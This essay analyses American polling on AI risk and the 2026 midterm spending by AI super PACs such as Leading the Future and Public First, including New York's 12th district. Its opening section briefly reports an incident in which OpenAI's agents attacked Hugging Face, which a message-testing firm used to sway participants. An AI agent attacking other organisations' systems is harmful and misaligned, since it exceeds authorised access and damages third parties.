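More recent evidence comes from Engagious, a message-testing firm that ran dial tests with groups of conservatives and liberals. Participants in a dial test turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a late-July script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. By mid-August the firm had replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.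 Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made talk of future dangers seem much less like fearmongering.

The result makes sense, because someone who suspects Amodei of marketing his products can dismiss his predictions more easily than a break-in that happened. But Engagious does not name a sponsor, and it published neither scores nor the number of participants. It also made other changes to the script between the two rounds, acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanizing. The break-in may account for most of the result, but the test could not isolate its effect.

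Engagious also tested an optimistic script and found that participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. But the firm wrote both scripts and was looking for a story that would build support for safety rules, so a technology company might have written a more convincing optimistic one.

In July the participants supported all six measures Engagious described, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The measures included government testing, incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger controls on chip exports. Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" in general but accepted specific rules. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for a testing law without convincing people that AI could end the world.

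These results are consistent with existential risk ranking low in the MaxDiff study. Participants in that study read short messages and picked the ones most likely to make them act, while the Harvard audience listened for an hour and reported what they believed. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran their survey nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. Repeating it with a message about that attack would be a cheap way to find out whether people now respond differently.

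### Worried voters with other priorities

The March 2026 NBC News poll found that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). Yet AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's polling at about that time. The firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a slide deck from the same month, puts it 30th out of 40. The deck again used the MaxDiff method, asking people which issue facing America was the most important. Blue Rose Research made it with America Is All In, a climate campaign that has its own reasons to draw attention to data centers.

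An issue that ranks low can still do political damage. According to Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*, AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion in the same data. Politicians pay close attention to guns and abortion because some voters care about them intensely, which an average ranking can hide.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Rounding makes these last figures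 very approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority.

The article's title is a little unfair, because people may care about a danger without thinking their vote can affect it. The article suggests that the danger remains theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that a crisis could change opinion quickly.

The time period in the question also matters, because people who expect AI to become a big problem may not rank it among the biggest problems today. The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, as GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important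 political issue.

Americans seem to have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs without becoming more worried about AI overall. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in the summer of 2023. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026.

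All of these figures predate the attack on Hugging Face in July and the warnings in September, so they cannot show whether either made AI more salient. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's November exit polls were most concerned about the economy. Exit polls also showed wide opposition to local data centers.

These results may overlap more than they seem to. A voter who is angry about her electricity bill, or whose daughter cannot find a first job, will probably tell a pollster that the economy is the main issue, even if she blames AI. A message about AI could then change her vote without moving AI up her list of priorities. To detect this, a pollster would have to ask what people think is causing their economic problems, as well as which problems matter most.

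## What election campaigns did with these framings

The two networks of super PACs that spent the most on AI politics in 2026, Leading the Future and Public First, raised tens of millions of dollars from people with strong opinions about AI regulation, but usually ran ads about immigration, health care and jobs instead. Few people ranked AI among their main concerns, so this was a sensible way to win votes, but it makes the election results poor evidence of which account of AI voters believe.

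### Two networks and the crypto model

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, describes the aim as a "clear, consistent national framework" that would help the country beat China, as quoted in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir. The network supports Republicans through the super PAC American Mission and Democrats through another, Think Big.

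Public First wants stronger safeguards and also works with both parties. Its founder, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, told NOTUS that his side had "$50 million and 85% of the public sentiment," while the other side had $100 million and 15 percent. Polls show large majorities for safety rules, though slightly smaller than he claimed. Carson wanted candidates to know that they could talk about AI without a "Death Star" arriving to destroy them.

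The Death Star he had in mind was modeled on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Crypto groups spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. They also supported winning Democrats, including Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who later voted for a major crypto law.

Leading the Future shares some people with Fairshake, as well as its method. Besides Josh Vlasto, White points to Chris Lehane, a consultant who helped set up Fairshake and is now an OpenAI executive involved in Leading the Future. When employees of the crypto company Coinbase doubted that a bloc of crypto voters existed, Lehane told them they would simply invent one. The method was always likely to be harder to use on AI, because most voters probably had no strong opinion about crypto rules, while they already leaned toward the other side on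 AI.

### What Anthropic's money could pay for

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the nonprofit tied to the Public First super PACs, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that the nonprofit may not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The company says it wanted to raise "the salience of this urgent policy debate."

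Few people knew about this condition at first. News outlets reported for weeks that Anthropic was paying for election ads, and neither the company nor the nonprofit corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the condition in April, after a journalist asked whether its donation complied with laws that bar government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* suggests that the confusion helped Public First, because rivals and donors thought a very rich company was backing its campaigns.

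The restriction still allows ads that look much like campaign ads. An ad from Public First Action told New Jersey viewers that the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. The ad did not tell anyone how to vote, so it does not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules.

Anthropic's donation can also help the nonprofit spend other donors' money on elections. Tax rules forbid a group of this kind from making electoral politics its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean half or more of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay under that limit. By June, the group said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic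 had given only its first $20 million by then, so about three-quarters of the money had come from other donors.

Anthropic's condition limits the company's own donation, but its leaders and staff can still spend on elections directly. Sledge reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First network. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that in April the company formed a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which can give to candidates using voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee.

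### What the ads talked about

The table compares six ads or sets of ads from the campaign.

| Subject | Sponsor | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Val Hoyle, Oregon Democrat | One of the two AI networks | She stands up to big pharma and fights for local jobs |
| Josh Gottheimer, New Jersey Democrat | Public First Action | Call him and ask him to "stand strong for AI safeguards" |
| Alex Bores, New York Democrat, late 2025 | Leading the Future | He supports regulating AI |
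| Alex Bores, later in the campaign | Leading the Future | He used to work for Palantir |
| Roger Marshall, Kansas Republican | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | AI is good, but Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit" |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Republican | Government That Works PAC, which supports Democrats | Data centers are paying for her campaign |

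Like the ad for Hoyle, most of the AI networks' ads did not mention AI. Political Bytes (2026) found that both sides' ads rarely mentioned the technology and focused on immigration and health care instead. In Texas, American Mission spent about $747,000 on a congressional candidate named Gober and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, who won her Republican primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that most such ads did not explicitly mention AI, although many of the candidates signaled their support for it on their websites.

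Groups that want a friendly legislator commonly campaign on whatever issue will get that person elected, as Fairshake did in 2024. But a candidate who wins on a promise to fight drug companies has no mandate from voters on AI, regardless of what the donors wanted.

The ads about Palantir are more awkward for Leading the Future, because the network was taking money from Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, while telling Manhattan Democrats to distrust Bores for having been an engineer there. Bores's campaign complained that the ads also portrayed him as secretly working for the AI industry. Both messages appealed to the suspicion of technology companies that Sanders and Steve Bannon encourage, and the ads' funders presumably did not share that suspicion. Leading the Future had first attacked Bores's support for regulation, so its move to other subjects suggests that it did not expect its case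 against AI rules to persuade Democratic voters.

Public First had less reason to hide its position on AI, since most voters agreed with it. It may have avoided the subject simply because those voters didn't care much about it. Its election ads were at odds with Anthropic's stated aim of making AI more salient, since an ad about drug prices doesn't draw attention to AI.

### New York's 12th district

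Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose him as its first target when he ran for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district is heavily Democratic, so the winner of the June Democratic primary was almost certain to win the general election.

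By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Public First's Democratic arm responded with an initial $450,000. Other groups joined in, and by mid-June supporters of AI rules had spent more than $10 million for Bores, and Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who invests in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million, according to Fortune (2026).

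Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 35 percent to 39.1 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The Information reported a gap of about 5,000 votes. Based on these figures, roughly 122,000 people voted, so the AI groups spent about $225 per vote cast.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

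Published totals for the race differ mainly because they include different groups.

| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | Groups included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Not given separately | Not given separately | $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First only |
| NOTUS | About $13 million | About $8 million | About $21 million | The same two networks |
| Stan | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million | About $23 million | The same two networks |
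| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | All AI groups on both sides |
| AInauten | $19.26 million | $8.15 million | $27.41 million | All AI groups on both sides |

The figures in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* closely match Sledge's total. Dream NYC and Larsen's You Can Push Back, two other super PACs that supported Bores, provided most of the remaining $6 million. The Verge gave a slightly higher total, $27.83 million, on the day of the vote. Stan's figure for Public First is harder to explain, but it may include some spending by allied groups.

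These totals exclude the $10 million that a super PAC with money from former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to help Lasher. That spending had no obvious connection to AI, but it probably affected the result as much as anything the AI groups did.

### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). She calculates that $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Her Democratic total includes all the New York money, because it supported or opposed a candidate in a Democratic primary. Without that race, the groups' spending would have leaned slightly toward Republicans, by about $29 million to $23 million.

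The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) in The Intercept. Sledge also found that just 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million then, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke federal disclosure rules.

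That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI's president had helped fund Leading the Future, but he had no obvious interest in admitting that his allies had wasted their money. By then he had also publicly joined the calls for more oversight, so the spending was embarrassing for OpenAI whether or not it worked.

Leading the Future put more money into South Carolina's Senate race than into any other competitive general election race. Darline Graham had taken over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July, and in an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that an outside group ran an ad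 claiming that Washington insiders had handpicked Graham and that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations."

The claim about money was roughly right. AI investors and executives who wanted fewer rules funded the super PACs that supported Graham, although by law the money could not go through Graham's own campaign. Stan puts the spending for Graham at $4.8 million. Rouhandeh counted $4.5 million a few days before the election, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million the day after it.

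Even the lowest of these figures looks too high to fit Sledge's 5 percent, which would be only about $3 million of the two networks' spending. But some of Graham's support came during her primary runoff, and some may have come after Sledge's analysis. The race may also have counted as safe for Republicans for part of the time. A *New York Times* and Siena poll released October 28 showed the candidates tied at 48 percent, and Andrews won.

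### Whether the money failed

Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* that the election results proved organized people could beat organized money. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," according to Stan.

But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that they flipped at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. A group that had backed Republicans in close races would have done badly, whatever its reason for backing them. The following races from White's results show the problem.

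| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for the Republican, $4.1–4.8 million | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for the Republican, just over $1 million | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for the Republican, $810,000 | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future for the Republican in the primary, $509,000; a pro-regulation group against her in November, $612,000 | Democrat |
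| Colorado 8 | Public First against the Republican, $600,000 | Democrat |
| Alabama 2 | Public First for the Republican in the primary, $960,000 | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for the Republican in the primary, $263,000 | Republican |

Democrats won six of the seven races, and knowing which AI network had spent money would add very little to a prediction based on party alone. Public First made the same arguments about AI in Alabama, where its side lost, and in Colorado, where its side won.

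Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger about data centers fueled some Democratic victories. That is plausible in South Carolina, where Andrews talked about data centers constantly. But Democrats also won the Senate race in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and Andrews herself said voters wanted lower costs, an end to the war and better health care. To show that the "Data Center Darline" label made a difference, an analyst would need evidence that Graham lost more ground than similar Republicans whose opponents did not attack them over data centers.

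Sherrod Brown's two most recent Senate races in Ohio show why it is risky to credit or blame money for an election result. Crypto groups spent about $40 million there in 2024, when Republicans had a strong year, and Brown lost. Fairshake announced that he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts." In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him out, and he won. The spending may have helped his opponents in both races, but it could not overcome the swing toward Democrats in 2026, and Fairshake probably took too much credit in 2024. Leading the Future had copied Fairshake's approach, which may never have been as effective as it looked.

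Safe seats cause the opposite mistake by making money look effective. Fairshake's network told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorts the races by how close they were and finds that the network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and ten of the 18 competitive ones. If the network had chosen its candidate in each competitive race by coin flip, it would have expected to back nine winners, for an overall success rate of 90 percent.

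Backing incumbents also makes a group's win record look better. Adam Kovacevich, the technology lobbyist, told Rogelberg that AI groups mostly support sitting members, who usually win anyway. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so its record there would have looked good even without its ads.

Campaign spending may have more effect in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party and often know little about the candidates. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. In close general elections, they lost three races out of four. This suggests that November's results understate what the AI networks could achieve elsewhere, though it does not prove that the crypto groups' ads worked, because the groups chose which primaries to enter.

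The AI groups spent a great deal and won very few close races. But most of the November losses probably had another cause, and most of the groups' general election money went to races that were never in doubt, so the results don't show that their spending failed.

### Whether the attacks made Bores, and whether safety won

Supporters of AI rules drew a different lesson from New York. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of Congress. On the day Bores became a target, the watchdog group The Tech Oversight Project (2025) had predicted that the attacks would bolster his reputation as an AI safety champion. Bores said the spending helped make AI a more prominent issue.

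The attacks made him better known outside New York, but it is less clear that they won him votes. Leading the Future attacked him more than seven months before the primary, when many voters had probably not heard of most of the candidates. A serious contender can rise well above single digits in that time even without being attacked. His supporters also spent more than twice as much as his attackers, and their ads may have helped him more than sympathy did.

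The two explanations overlap, because much of the money supporting Bores was a response to the attacks on him. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days around the primary and attributed the surge to a backlash against its opponents' spending. So the attacks may well have helped Bores indirectly by persuading donors to defend him, even if they changed few voters' minds. Everyone making the stronger claim was on his side and had an obvious reason to tell the industry that attacking their allies would backfire.

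Both networks could also claim success from Lasher's victory. Leading the Future had defeated its target, and Public First could say that the district had elected a supporter of the RAISE Act. Supporters of AI rules have the better case on policy, since Lasher promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. If Leading the Future spent its $8 million to keep that agenda out of Congress, the spending did not achieve its aim.

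Both leading candidates had supported the same law, so voters did not have to choose between safety and deregulation. Lasher had worked for Nadler, and Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and Bloomberg all endorsed him. He ran largely on housing, affordability and his long experience in Democratic politics. Voters had plenty of reasons to choose him that were unrelated to AI, and those who cared only about AI could reasonably have chosen either man.

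Nationally, too, a large Democratic victory was likely to produce a Congress more skeptical of the industry, even if AI had not affected anyone's vote. Newsweek scores members of Congress on AI from one, for a skeptic, to five, for a booster, and Rouhandeh reports that on data centers Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Supporters of regulation gained from the election, but that is weak evidence that their arguments persuaded anyone.

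### Spending as a message to legislators

Much of the spending makes more sense if it was really aimed at politicians, as Kovacevich also told Rogelberg. Leading the Future was warning legislators not to lead a push for AI rules, and Public First was promising to help those who did. In his concession speech, Bores likewise said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had "decided they wanted to make me an example."

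The best evidence for this explanation is that Leading the Future spent $8 million against one sponsor of the RAISE Act in a race that another sponsor won. As a way to keep supporters of the Act out of Congress, that was close to useless. As a warning against being the person who writes the next such law, it was logical, because Bores had led the effort and Lasher had joined it. (The network may also have thought that Bores, a former engineer, would be more effective at regulating AI once he got to Washington.)

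A warning of this kind can be cheap. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, so $8 million spent on one of them comes to roughly $1,100 for each legislator who might take notice. State legislators were a natural audience because they had written most of the AI laws that the industry disliked.

Spending on safe seats fits the same explanation, though its message is friendlier. A group that runs ads for a member of Congress who is certain to win shows that member its gratitude, even though the ads don't change who holds the seat. Sledge told The Intercept that the goal might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress," because a few members who can stop a bill may be as useful as many who can pass one. This would also explain why a group might be content with changing almost nothing in an election.

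It is harder to establish how well the warning worked. Fairshake boasted when Brown lost in 2024, which makes sense for a group that wants to be feared. After Bores lost, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails," now using its opponents' favorite word, "guardrails." Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. The network may also have decided that boasting would be unpopular.

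Other politicians did not act frightened. Doug Fiefia attacked technology money and won in Utah on the same day Bores lost. By the fall, according to Sledge, general election candidates were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor, sponsored a bill to stop them from raising household electricity costs. Groups skeptical of AI still spent more against him than against anyone else, so other Republicans may conclude that changing position late gives little protection.

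It would be harder to tell whether legislators were frightened, but the state legislatures that meet in January 2027 could provide evidence. If the warning worked, fewer members than in 2026 should be willing to be the lead sponsor of a frontier AI bill, even if just as many would vote for one.
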